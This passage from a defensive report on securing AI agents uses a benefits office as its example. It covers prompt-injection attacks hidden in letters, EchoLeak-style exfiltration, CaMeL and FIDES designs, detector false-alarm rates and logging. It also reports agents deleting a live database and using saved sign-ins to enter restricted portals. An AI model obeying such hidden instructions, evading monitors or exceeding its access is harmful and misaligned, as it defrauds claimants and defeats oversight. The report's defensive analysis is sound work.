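- **Data returned:** The database supplies the claimant's current rent but withholds her identity number.
- **Delegation:** If the agent asks a second agent to look up local rents, the second agent gets no access to case files.

Tight limits also block legitimate work. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), researchers drew up each task's list of permitted tools from the user's request alone, before the agent read anything else. This removed about 93% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks described earlier. But at least 15% of legitimate tasks needed a tool missing from the list. The 93% figure comes from tests on an older agent that was easy to fool. In a small trial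 of a newer agent without any defence, the attack failed in all 20 runs.

Restrictions reduce an AI system's usefulness less when a person can approve exceptions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) measured a loss of 8.6 percentage points in usefulness on AgentDojo when a simulated user could approve some of the blocked actions. The model can also be trained to request fewer permissions. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), such training raised the rate at which a model completed tasks safely by 34 points. The model could still request more permissions than it needs, so the office would need software that can deny those requests.

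### Separate identities, short-lived keys and isolation

Permissions are hard to enforce if several agents share one account. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own digital key, and keeping a register of approved agents and their roles. Other systems then reject any key that isn't in the register. The office can also see in its logs which agent changed a record, and can shut that agent down without stopping the others.

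The agencies also recommend keys that expire when the job is finished. A key that opened one case file for ten minutes would have been much less useful to the attackers who stole keys through LiteLLM than a permanent password to the whole database. Expiring keys would not have solved the problem entirely, because malicious code that stays on the agent's server may be able to request new ones.

Software should also check permissions at every request. The agencies describe an imaginary customer-support agent whose permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker compromises its scheduling software, and the agent keeps using the old approval to reach account functions. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

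Isolation would have made that last step harder. An isolated agent runs in a closed environment, often called a sandbox, and can reach only the systems its task requires. The agencies advise separating high-risk agents from others. They also advise denying agents write access to their own logs, so that a compromised agent can't erase the evidence.

Limits on outgoing connections make it harder to steal data. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. EchoLeak depended on all three. The brief discusses a proposal to deny any agent at least one of them. The benefits office can't easily stop its agent from reading letters or case files, so it would have to restrict external communication, for example by letting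 the agent contact only the case database and the model's server.

A list of approved destinations needs careful checking, because EchoLeak got round one through an approved Microsoft service. Blocking outgoing connections also doesn't stop fraud inside the office's own systems. If a thief gets an agent to change the bank details in a case file, the payment system will send him the money without the agent having to send anything out.

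### Six design patterns

Designers can also arrange a system's parts to keep untrusted text away from its tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
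|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches a request to a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to a form, and never sees the results. | Make it choose the wrong action from the list. |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside text. | Change what goes into a call, such as the wording of an email. |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Software or another model combines the answers. | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document. |
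| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools. Another reads outside text but has no tools. | Corrupt the text that the second model produces. |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which software then runs. | Corrupt the data that passes through the program. |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer. | Influence the first step, which still depends on the message. |

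A public chatbot that directs people to forms could use the action selector pattern, though it would fail on any request its developers hadn't foreseen. The map-reduce pattern would suit sorting letters, because a malicious letter could affect only its own sorting.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also discuss a shop's chatbot that can cancel orders. They recommend having customers prove who they are, or having the software block access to other people's data during the conversation. An identity check would also have protected the woman whose former partner quoted her case number.

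### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the letter

CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with code that the planning model writes in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its three main parts. The planning model sees the user's request but no outside text. The reading model processes outside text and has no tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.

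Suppose a caseworker asks the system to record the new rent from a letter in case 4172. Before any model sees the letter, the planning model writes a short program along these lines:

```
letter = get_letter(case=4172)
rent = ask_reader("What is the new monthly rent?", letter, answer=number)
update_rent(case=4172, amount=rent)
```

The interpreter fetches the letter and passes it to the reading model. A hidden paragraph asking for new bank details may deceive that model, but the model can return only a number here. The interpreter stores the number under the name "rent" without showing it to the planning model. The program has no line that changes bank details, and the letter can't add one. A program can have branches, such as one for a new rent and another for a new address, but the planning model has to write them all in advance.

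An attacker might still misuse a line already in the program. Suppose the program sends a case summary to the address in the letter, and the thief has put his own address there. CaMeL guards against this by labelling each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks those labels and allows or blocks the call. Here the policy would block the call because only the claimant and her caseworkers may read the summary, and the address comes from an unverified letter.

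In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how much security comes from separating planning from reading. They adapted AgentDojo so that several agents shared each task, and tried 949 combinations of task and attack on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. They had turned the policies off, so the improvement came from the separation alone.

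CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it cut the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Programmers also have to describe the format of each tool's results in advance, because the planning model must write code to handle results it hasn't seen.

All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked a group of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction, which one agent copied into its request to the agent that sent messages. The second agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between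 agents separately. No attack then succeeded against any of the five models, but scores on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test even without CaMeL, so an office using that model would have accepted CaMeL's drawbacks without any measured benefit. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show how the model would fare against attackers who adapt. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection against unplanned actions doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

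That protection still depends on correct software and suitable policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences and finds that some kinds of task require looser rules. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole job, such as one requiring the office to notify the claimant after every change. Their extension checks the complete plan before it runs and has the planning model repair any plan that breaks a rule.

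CaMeL is harder to use with an agent that operates software through a screen, as a council might want for its old case-management system. The planning model has to prepare for every window and error message without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a version that kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. They also showed that an attacker could steer the agent down a harmful branch of its plan. For example, the plan might include closing any cookie notice, and the attacker could disguise an advertisement as one.

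### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built a more flexible system at Microsoft called FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). Its planning model chooses one step at a time and can read outside text when a task requires it, but it then loses some of its permissions.

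FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything made from both kinds of data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the system combines two documents, only people who may read both can read the result. If the benefits office's agent combines a tenant's file with her landlord's, the tenant may read the first and the landlord the second, but only the caseworkers may read both, so the software would refuse to send the combined text to the tenant or the landlord.

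FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model by storing it under a name, much as CaMeL does. If the planning model opens the text, the software treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks any later action with serious consequences, such as a payment. The planning model can often avoid this by sending a yes-or-no question about the text to a separate model. A policy may accept the answer even though it came from untrusted text, because a single yes or no leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

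In tests on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and none succeeded against FIDES. With the policy checks turned off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the planning model could open malicious text and carry on as before. Adding the checks to the basic agent also stopped every attack, but made the agent much less useful. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when it was not under attack.

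| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The banking result matters most for an office that pays benefits. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent. A better model reduces the loss but can't eliminate it, because some tasks depend on instructions in untrusted text.

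Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. Agents without it often need a person to approve each important action, but the figures for unprotected agents assume they can act freely. The researchers therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without any human approval. With the model o3-mini, a basic agent that needed approval for every important action finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and the researchers' own system, PRUDENTIA, finished 59.1%.

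PRUDENTIA tells the planning model the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. It can also ask a person to approve a piece of text once, rather than approve every action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the person gives one approval instead of ten. Information-flow control can therefore save work for an office that would otherwise check every action, but one mistaken approval can affect every action based on that text.

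### The benefits office redesigned

The office's original agent did all its work through one account with a permanent password. The redesign starts from what a letter writer is entitled to do, which is to report a change and ask the office to act on it.

In the new system, ordinary software sets the order of the steps. It matches each letter to a case by name and number, and sends any letter that doesn't match to a caseworker. A model with no tools reads the letter and extracts the type of change and the new rent. A second model, which doesn't see the letter, drafts a reply from the new rent and a few fields in the file. Each part has its own identity and a key that works for one case and expires after ten minutes.

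| | Permission before | Worst outcome before | Permission after | Worst outcome after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case files | Read all of them | One letter exposes thousands of claimants' addresses | Read a few fields in the matching file | A draft contains details from one file that it didn't need |
| Bank details | Change them in any case | A month's payments go to a thief | None; claimants make changes online after a second proof of identity | A letter changes nothing, though a thief may try to defeat the identity check |
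| Rent | Change it in any case | False rents lead to wrong payments across the office | Propose one figure, within set limits, to a caseworker | The caseworker accepts a false figure and one payment is wrong |
| Replies | Send them to any address | A thief receives confidential files | Save a draft; software adds the address on record | The right claimant receives a misleading letter |
| Web and staff email | Search and read both | A stranger's web page takes control of the agent | None; staff load a checked table of local rents | The table is out of date |
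| Memory | Keep notes from one case to the next | A false instruction affects letters for months | None after the case closes | A claimant has to answer the same question twice |

Before the redesign, one malicious letter could have affected a hundred cases. Now a letter can affect only one case, and a caseworker has to accept the change before it affects a payment. A hundred malicious letters might still affect a hundred cases, but only if caseworkers made a separate mistake on each one.

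The redesign also takes up staff time. If 500 letters a day report a new rent and a caseworker spends 30 seconds checking each figure, the checks add just over four hours of staff work a day. Caseworkers also have to answer any other questions in a letter, because the drafting model never receives them. But the redesign keeps much of the system's usefulness, since software still sorts the letters, finds the figures and writes the routine drafts.

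### Whether to use agents for sensitive work

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a stricter limit, with agents used only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In their May 2026 guidance, they say organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They advise organisations to start small, expand an agent's role only after evaluating it, and assume that it may behave unexpectedly. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simpler software might do it or the organisation might be able to stop doing it.

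The obvious objection to this advice is that it gives up much of an agent's value. The Frontier Model Forum warns, more mildly, that restricting an agent's scope may limit its usability. The problem is greater for a benefits office, where almost every task involves somebody's income, health or home. If the office followed the advice literally, its agents might be limited to tasks such as booking meeting rooms and sorting press cuttings.

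The advice is less restrictive than this suggests, because it covers agents rather than every use of a language model. In the redesigned office, software determines the steps and a caseworker makes the change, so little of the system still counts as an agent. The office mainly gives up the chance to let a model choose and carry out actions on claimants' records by itself. That is reasonable for bank details, where one mistake can cost a family its rent.

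The objection is stronger for sensitive tasks whose mistakes are easy to reverse, such as moving a claimant's appointment. CaMeL and FIDES suggest that an agent could do some of this work safely, but the evidence comes from simulated tasks, and a public body may have trouble buying anything similar. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. None fully combined little effort for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement by predictable software. The five commercial agents it examined, from OpenAI and Anthropic, often left users to choose between frequent requests for approval and an AI reviewer whose decisions they could barely see or control. The agencies present their advice as suitable until standards and testing methods mature, and for now few offices could show that their own agent deserves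 an exception.

### Wrong answers within the permitted scope

Limiting a model's actions doesn't make its output true. If a thief's letter gives a false rent, the model that reads it can extract the figure correctly and every check will pass. A hidden instruction can also change text that the system is allowed to write. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes a model produce an empty summary. In the benefits office, a hidden instruction in a letter might make a model omit a claimant's mention of an eviction notice from the summary that a caseworker reads. The model could do this without using a forbidden tool, and the claimant could lose her home before anyone opened the original.

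The same is true of errors that no attacker caused. Kolluri and colleagues note that information-flow control can't guarantee safety when a model invents a fact or misunderstands its task. It also can't correct a political slant that a model picked up in training. The foreign ministry analyst described earlier could use a perfectly isolated system and still receive a briefing that repeats a false claim about a village.

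Labels can also be wrong. If the office marks everything on its staff wiki as trusted, the label will also cover the dishonest contractor's page about changing bank details by email. CaMeL and FIDES also treat the person making the request as trusted, and neither is designed to stop a caseworker who asks the system to record a higher rent in her cousin's case.

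## Monitoring systems: what they record and what they detect

A monitoring system records what an AI system does and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Narrow permissions limit the damage from an attack, but an attacker can still do some harm within them, and without monitoring, staff may not know that an attack is happening. Two figures describe how well a monitoring system works: the detection rate, which is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that raise one. A buyer needs both, because software that raised an alarm for every event would have a perfect detection rate but a false alarm rate of 100%.

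### From a thief's letter to an analyst

Suppose the benefits office never redesigned its agent, so the agent can still change bank details. It handles 10,000 messages a day. One of them is the letter described earlier, in which a thief hid instructions to redirect a claimant's payments, and the agent follows those instructions.

The software logs every step, from the letter to the new bank details, with the time, the case number and the agent's identity. The office now has evidence of the attack, but nobody has looked at it.

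The monitoring system checks these records against rules written by staff. One rule raises an alarm when the same bank account appears in two unrelated cases. The thief's account has appeared in only one so far, so it has not triggered the alarm. Rules cost little to run and are predictable, but they detect only the problems staff anticipated.

The system also compares the agent's activity with a behavioural baseline, a description of its usual behaviour drawn from past records. The agent normally changes between 80 and 120 sets of bank details a day, so one extra change doesn't stand out. A baseline can reveal an attack nobody foresaw, but it can also cause false alarms, for example when a local bank closes and hundreds of claimants move their accounts in the same week. If the thief was already active when the office drew up the baseline, the system treats the thefts as normal.

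Finally, a detector model checks the letter. This is usually a small model trained on examples of malicious and harmless text. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the office chooses the threshold for an alarm. The letter scores 0.93, above the office's threshold of 0.9. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms.

An analyst opens the alarm 40 minutes later, after the agent has handled nearly 300 more messages. In a ten-minute check, she finds the hidden paragraph, compares it with the agent's change and phones the claimant, who has not changed banks.

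The office could instead run the detector before the agent reads each letter and hold back any that score high. That would prevent the theft, but every false alarm would delay a genuine claim.

### What the office needs to record

David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean logging the model's full input and output and its use of tools. ASD's ACSC and its partners also want organisations to monitor an agent's internal processes, such as what it saves to memory.

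| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including retrieved documents and their sources | The hidden paragraph, and the letter or web page it came from | Whether the text had any effect |
| Outputs | A summary that leaves out an eviction notice, if somebody compares it with the letter | Actions that the model doesn't mention |
| Tool calls and their results | Which record the agent changed, with the old and new values | The reason for the change |
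| Failed calls | Attempts to use a forbidden tool or open another claimant's file | Attacks that stay within the agent's permissions |
| Changes to permissions and identities | An agent that can suddenly read more files, or a key that nobody approved | Misuse of permissions that the agent already had |
| Notes saved to memory | The letter behind an instruction that the agent follows months later | Attacks that finish within one task |

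Failed calls are worth recording even though they change nothing. David C argues that they can expose an attack early, since an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed. Narrow permissions make this record more useful. If an agent that handles rent changes has no tool for changing bank details, a hidden instruction to change them can only produce a failed call. In the original system, the same instruction would have produced a successful call that looked ordinary. Some failed calls will be the model's own mistakes, so the office still needs someone who can distinguish them from attacks.

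### Why a hijacked agent looks normal

The agent changes the bank details in one case at 10:14 because the claimant asked it to, and in another at 10:16 because it followed a paragraph hidden by a thief. The case database records the same agent, the same tool and a valid key both times, so the theft looks like routine work, as it did with the purchasing agent described earlier.

The same problem arises when an outsider steals the agent's key, because everything the outsider does appears under the agent's name. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may find nothing until the outsider does something clearly unusual. Logging in at three in the morning or opening 400 files in an hour might expose a dishonest caseworker, but both are normal for an agent.

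To tell the two changes apart, an analyst has to see the letter that came before each one. This is easy if every record carries a reference number for the task, but very hard if the letter, the model's output and the database change are in three logs with slightly different clocks. The agencies recommend a unified log for all exchanges between agents. They also suggest automatic checks for differences between what an agent states it will do and what it does.

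Even a unified log has gaps, because tools may run outside the part of the system the office can monitor. An address-lookup plug-in that runs on its developer's server could pass claimants' addresses to somebody else, and the office's log would show only a successful lookup.

### Large logs full of personal data

Agent logs grow quickly because the software usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If a letter and its case file fill ten pages and the agent takes 12 steps, a complete log contains at least 120 pages, most of them repeated. At 10,000 messages a day, that comes to at least 1.2 million pages a day. Storing each document once and referring to it by number would cut the daily total to roughly 100,000 pages plus the model's outputs.

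The remaining text is still hard to use. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe agent logs as often repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. An analyst can't reliably reconstruct what happened by running the agent again, because the same input can lead to a different action. Having a language model read the logs would save time, but hostile text in them can mislead the model. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) reports this problem in AI security agents.

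A complete log is also a new store of personal data. The case database may let only two caseworkers open the file of a woman who moved to escape her former partner. If the agent reads that file, her new address goes into the log, where every analyst and perhaps a contractor can search for it. Over 250 working days, the log would collect text from 2.5 million messages, along with caseworkers' questions to the system. Managers could use those questions to judge staff, which would give caseworkers another reason to prefer an unapproved chatbot.

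The office can reduce this risk without losing the log's value. It can replace each bank account number with a code that is always the same for that account, which hides the number from readers but still lets the rule about repeated accounts work. It can keep the full letters in a separate store that an analyst may open only for a particular alarm. It can also delete old records, but deleting them early can remove evidence needed later. In the earlier example of a false instruction in an agent's memory, the harm came three months after the letter, so an office that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have the record of where the instruction came from.

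### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose that one of the office's 10,000 daily messages is malicious, and that its detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. On an average day, the office gets 0.95 real alarms and about 100 false ones, which is 1% of the 9,999 harmless messages. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.94%

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the checks take nearly 17 hours a day, more than the full working time of two analysts. The table shows how this time changes with the false alarm rate.

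| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 167 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.7% | 1.8 hours |
| 0.01% | 1 | 49% | 20 minutes |

A better detection rate barely changes these figures. If the detector caught every attack but kept its 1% false alarm rate, the share of real alarms would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. One attack a day is also a lot for most offices. With one a month, analysts would spend about 500 hours checking some 3,000 false alarms for each attack.

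Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, did a similar calculation for two detectors they had trained. In a test where attacks were common, both scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With 999 harmless texts for every attack, only 7% of one detector's alarms would be correct, and 4% of the other's. At the benefits office's ratio of one in 10,000, the better detector's figure would fall to about 0.7%.

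### Measured rates

The 95% and 1% in the example are assumptions, and few detectors achieve both on the kind of text an agent reads. In the broadest recent comparison, *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on the results tools return to an agent, such as calendar entries and lists of transactions.

Liu first ran the correct tool calls for each simulated task without a language model or an attacker, so all the results were harmless. Liu then planted malicious text in the simulated data and ran the same calls again, so any result that differed from the first run contained an attack. The tasks came from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A third test, BIPIA, has instructions planted in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

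The table gives results for six of the detectors. The false alarm rates were measured at each detector's default threshold. For the detection rates, Liu adjusted every threshold so that 1% of harmless texts triggered a false alarm.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
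| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A council that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which caught 2% of the attacks on AgentDojo. Liu attributes this to PIGuard's published training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA texts. The training data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short separate prompts. This did not improve detection, as PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks it had seen in training and 56% of those it had not. Horizon-Labs had trained on none of the three tests' attacks, but its training data included instructions planted in documents and tool results. Detectors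 therefore seem to work best on texts that have the same form as their training examples, whatever the content of the attack.

The share of tasks stopped by false alarms can be higher than the false alarm rate. At its default threshold, the detector PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results on the AgentDojo benchmark, but it would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, because most tasks use several results and one false alarm is enough to stop a task. PIGuard gave the highest possible attack score to one harmless result, a short message confirming a new password.

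Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found much lower detection rates in *From Detection to Decision*. They ran four systems on 47,611 texts, and at a 1% false alarm rate the systems caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks. About three-quarters of the texts came from BIPIA, which helps to explain the difference. The larger Prompt Guard 2 also did badly on BIPIA in Liu's test.

Lan and colleagues also tested a common way to improve on a weak detector: sending doubtful cases to a stronger reviewer, in this case GPT-5.5. To miss fewer than 1% of attacks, they had to send more than 91.8% of all texts to the reviewer, and the combined system still blocked more than 40% of the harmless ones. They had set the reviewer to be extremely suspicious, so a different setting would block fewer texts and miss more attacks. The method also depends on the detector giving intermediate probabilities to the texts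 it misclassifies, and it often didn't. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks it missed an average probability of being attacks of only about 1%. Because 88% of the texts in this test were attacks, the results can't be used to predict how many letters a real office would have to review.

These detection rates all come from fixed collections of attacks. Liu treats them as upper limits because an attacker who knew the detector could evade it more often, and because most of the detectors in the adaptive-attack study described earlier failed. The false alarm rates are firmer evidence for a buyer because they don't depend on the attacker.

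### Letters that set off false alarms

Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless public prompts that resemble attacks, on subjects such as security and instructions for AI systems. Their best detector flagged 31% of them. Raising the threshold would have helped little, because the detector gave most of these prompts very high scores. Training on 419 extra harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on similar examples that the researchers had written, but left the rate for the public prompts at 31%.

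Two of the three detectors also flagged about a quarter of harmless passages from European Court of Human Rights cases, though for one of them the rate varied widely between training runs. In the simplest detector, the words that counted most towards an alarm included "disregard", "guidelines" and "instructions". A claimant might write "please disregard my earlier letter", and an appeal against a benefits decision might use all three words.

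Long documents also increase the risk of false alarms, because many detectors split a document into short passages and raise an alarm if any passage looks malicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) works out the effect for a 2,000-word document that a detector splits into 402 passages. With a 1% false alarm rate for each passage, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the document is 1 − 0.99^402, or 98%. Neighbouring passages tend to be alike, so the true figure would probably be lower. But to keep the rate for the whole document at 1%, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 40,000 passages.

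Several detectors have performed poorly on long texts. In the *LongPIBench* (2026) tests on long email collections, Prompt Guard 2 missed no attacks but flagged 95% of the harmless inputs, while the original Prompt Guard flagged only 1% of them but missed 98% of the attacks. *PIShield* (2025) also found extremely high false alarm rates for several detectors on long texts, although its own detector kept the rate low. A tenant's appeal with 40 pages of evidence is therefore much harder to screen than a one-page letter.

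The benefits office can measure a detector's false alarm rate with little work by running it on old letters that staff have already dealt with, but it needs a lot of them. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on 1,533 harmless results from τ-bench, but a detector with a true false alarm rate of 0.2% would also raise none about 5% of the time. At 10,000 messages a day, that rate would produce about 20 false alarms. The office can also try to reduce false alarms by changing the format of the text it gives the detector. When Liu removed the field names from tool results, PIGuard's false alarm rate on one test fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught nearly as many attacks.

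### When staff stop trusting the alarms

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alarms after many false ones. An analyst who has closed 100 false alarms since yesterday has good reason to expect the next one to be false. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that false alarms interrupt legitimate work and reduce trust in the safeguard.

Lack of time has the same effect even on an analyst who never gets tired. One person working seven and a half hours can check 45 alarms at ten minutes each. If the office gets 101 alarms a day, one of them real, and she picks which to check at random, she has a 45% chance of reaching the real one. The supplier's stated detection rate of 95% would still be accurate for the detector, but the rate for the office as a whole would be about 42%.

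She can read fewer false alarms by checking only the flagged messages that lead the agent to change bank details or a postal address. If 200 of the 10,000 messages lead to such a change, she can expect two false alarms a day, and nearly a third of her alarms will be real. This assumes that the detector makes mistakes on these messages as often as on others, and that the thief wants such a change. She would miss a letter that makes the model leave an eviction notice out of a summary, so the office should also check a sample of the rest. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest giving priority to cases where a safeguard blocked an action or a person refused to approve one.

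### Harm without an attacker

Detectors for prompt injection can't help when an agent causes harm without an attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied public reports of incidents involving agents. Of 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In these cases, the agent did its task but missed an ordinary hazard. In one, a programming agent deleted a live database that the company also used for development.

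Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents as simulations and made a matching version of each without the supposed cause. Agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the cause was absent. One simulation was based on an agent that had accessed Australian government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. In that simulation, agents used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 runs.

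The 62 incidents may overstate the accidental share of the harm, because successful thieves try to avoid publicity, while a deleted database is hard to hide. But they are a strong reason not to spend the whole monitoring budget on detectors that scan text. A rule that raises an alarm when an agent deletes more than ten records, or signs in to a system outside its task, works whether the cause is theft or a misunderstanding.

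### How well governments keep logs

Monitoring AI systems depends on ordinary logs, which audits show many US federal agencies have struggled to keep. The White House Office of Management and Budget set logging standards for agencies in 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, in which spies reached government networks through a software supplier. Agencies had until August 2023 to meet the highest level of the standards.

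The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Cybersecurity* (2023) that 20 of the 23 civilian agencies missed that deadline. Seventeen were still at the lowest level, which OMB labels "not effective". The agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical difficulties with logging and limits on sharing information about threats. They did better at monitoring individual computers for signs of attack. Sixteen of the 23 reported having the necessary software on at least 80% of their machines.

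In May 2026 GAO still listed all 19 of its logging recommendations as open because the agencies had not supplied enough evidence that they had acted. The agencies include the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits. GAO had already rebuked it in July 2025 for failing to implement the logging requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity failures leave US Social Security data at risk*.

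OMB replaced its logging standards on 22 May 2026. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) explains that logs under the old standards became expensive to maintain and that agencies needed advanced tools to make sense of them. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) requires each agency to submit a logging plan and gives it more freedom to fit the plan to its work and risks. FedScoop reports that agencies must keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year. PubKGroup adds that the logs must cover users' identities, network traffic and changes to permissions, including on systems that contractors run.

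In August 2026 CISA published technical guidance to go with the new rules. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes a self-assessment in the guidance that checks whether an agency's logs are usable and timely in practice. This is a better test than counting the types of log an agency keeps. But an agency could record every user, connection and permission change and still have no copy of a letter that misled its AI agent. The Irish survey described earlier found that few organisations had monitoring specific to AI.

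### Where monitoring works best

Even a weak detector can catch an attacker who keeps trying. If it catches 20% of malicious letters and its results for each letter are independent, a thief who sends ten has an 89% chance of setting off at least one alarm. A thief who has rehearsed against the same detector will do better, because whatever gets one letter past it may work for all ten. The rule about repeated bank accounts doesn't depend on the wording, so the thief would need a new account for every victim to avoid it. A thief who sends one well-rehearsed letter and takes one payment may never set off an alarm, so the office has to rely on narrow permissions to guard against that.

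Monitoring can also shorten an attack. Suppose a thief redirects payments in five cases a day and uses the same account each time. The rule raises an alarm at the second case, on the first morning. Without it, the office might learn of the thefts only when claimants complain about missing payments 20 working days later, after the thief has redirected payments in 100 cases.

Good logs then make the investigation much faster. An analyst can search for the thief's account number and find all the affected cases in minutes, along with the letter that caused each change. If the logs don't connect changes to letters and the thief used many accounts, staff may have to check every change of bank details over those 20 days. At 100 changes a day and ten minutes each, that would take 333 hours. Searchable logs also let the office look for attacks it missed. When researchers publish a new way of hiding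 instructions, staff can search six months of old letters for it and correct the affected records before the next payments go out.

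## Training the staff who work with AI systems

Public bodies hope that training will help staff notice problems that no rule or detector covers, such as a draft reply that ignores half of a claimant's letter. They also hope it will make staff less likely to paste such letters into unapproved chatbots. Most of the evidence on whether such training works comes from studies of phishing, in which criminals send emails that appear to come from a trusted sender.

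### What each group of staff needs to learn

All staff, including those who never use the office's own AI system, need to know what they must not enter into an AI tool and how someone might try to deceive them. A receptionist can leak a claimant's file through a free chatbot on her phone as easily as a caseworker can.

Operators need to know the limits of the system they work with. The caseworkers in the benefits office should learn that a letter can change what the model writes, and that a fluent summary may leave out the most important sentence. They should also learn the signs of manipulation, such as a draft that answers a question nobody asked or an agent that opens a file unrelated to the letter. They need to know how to pause the agent, whom to call and which records to keep. The next section covers the separate skill of deciding whether to approve an action the agent proposes.

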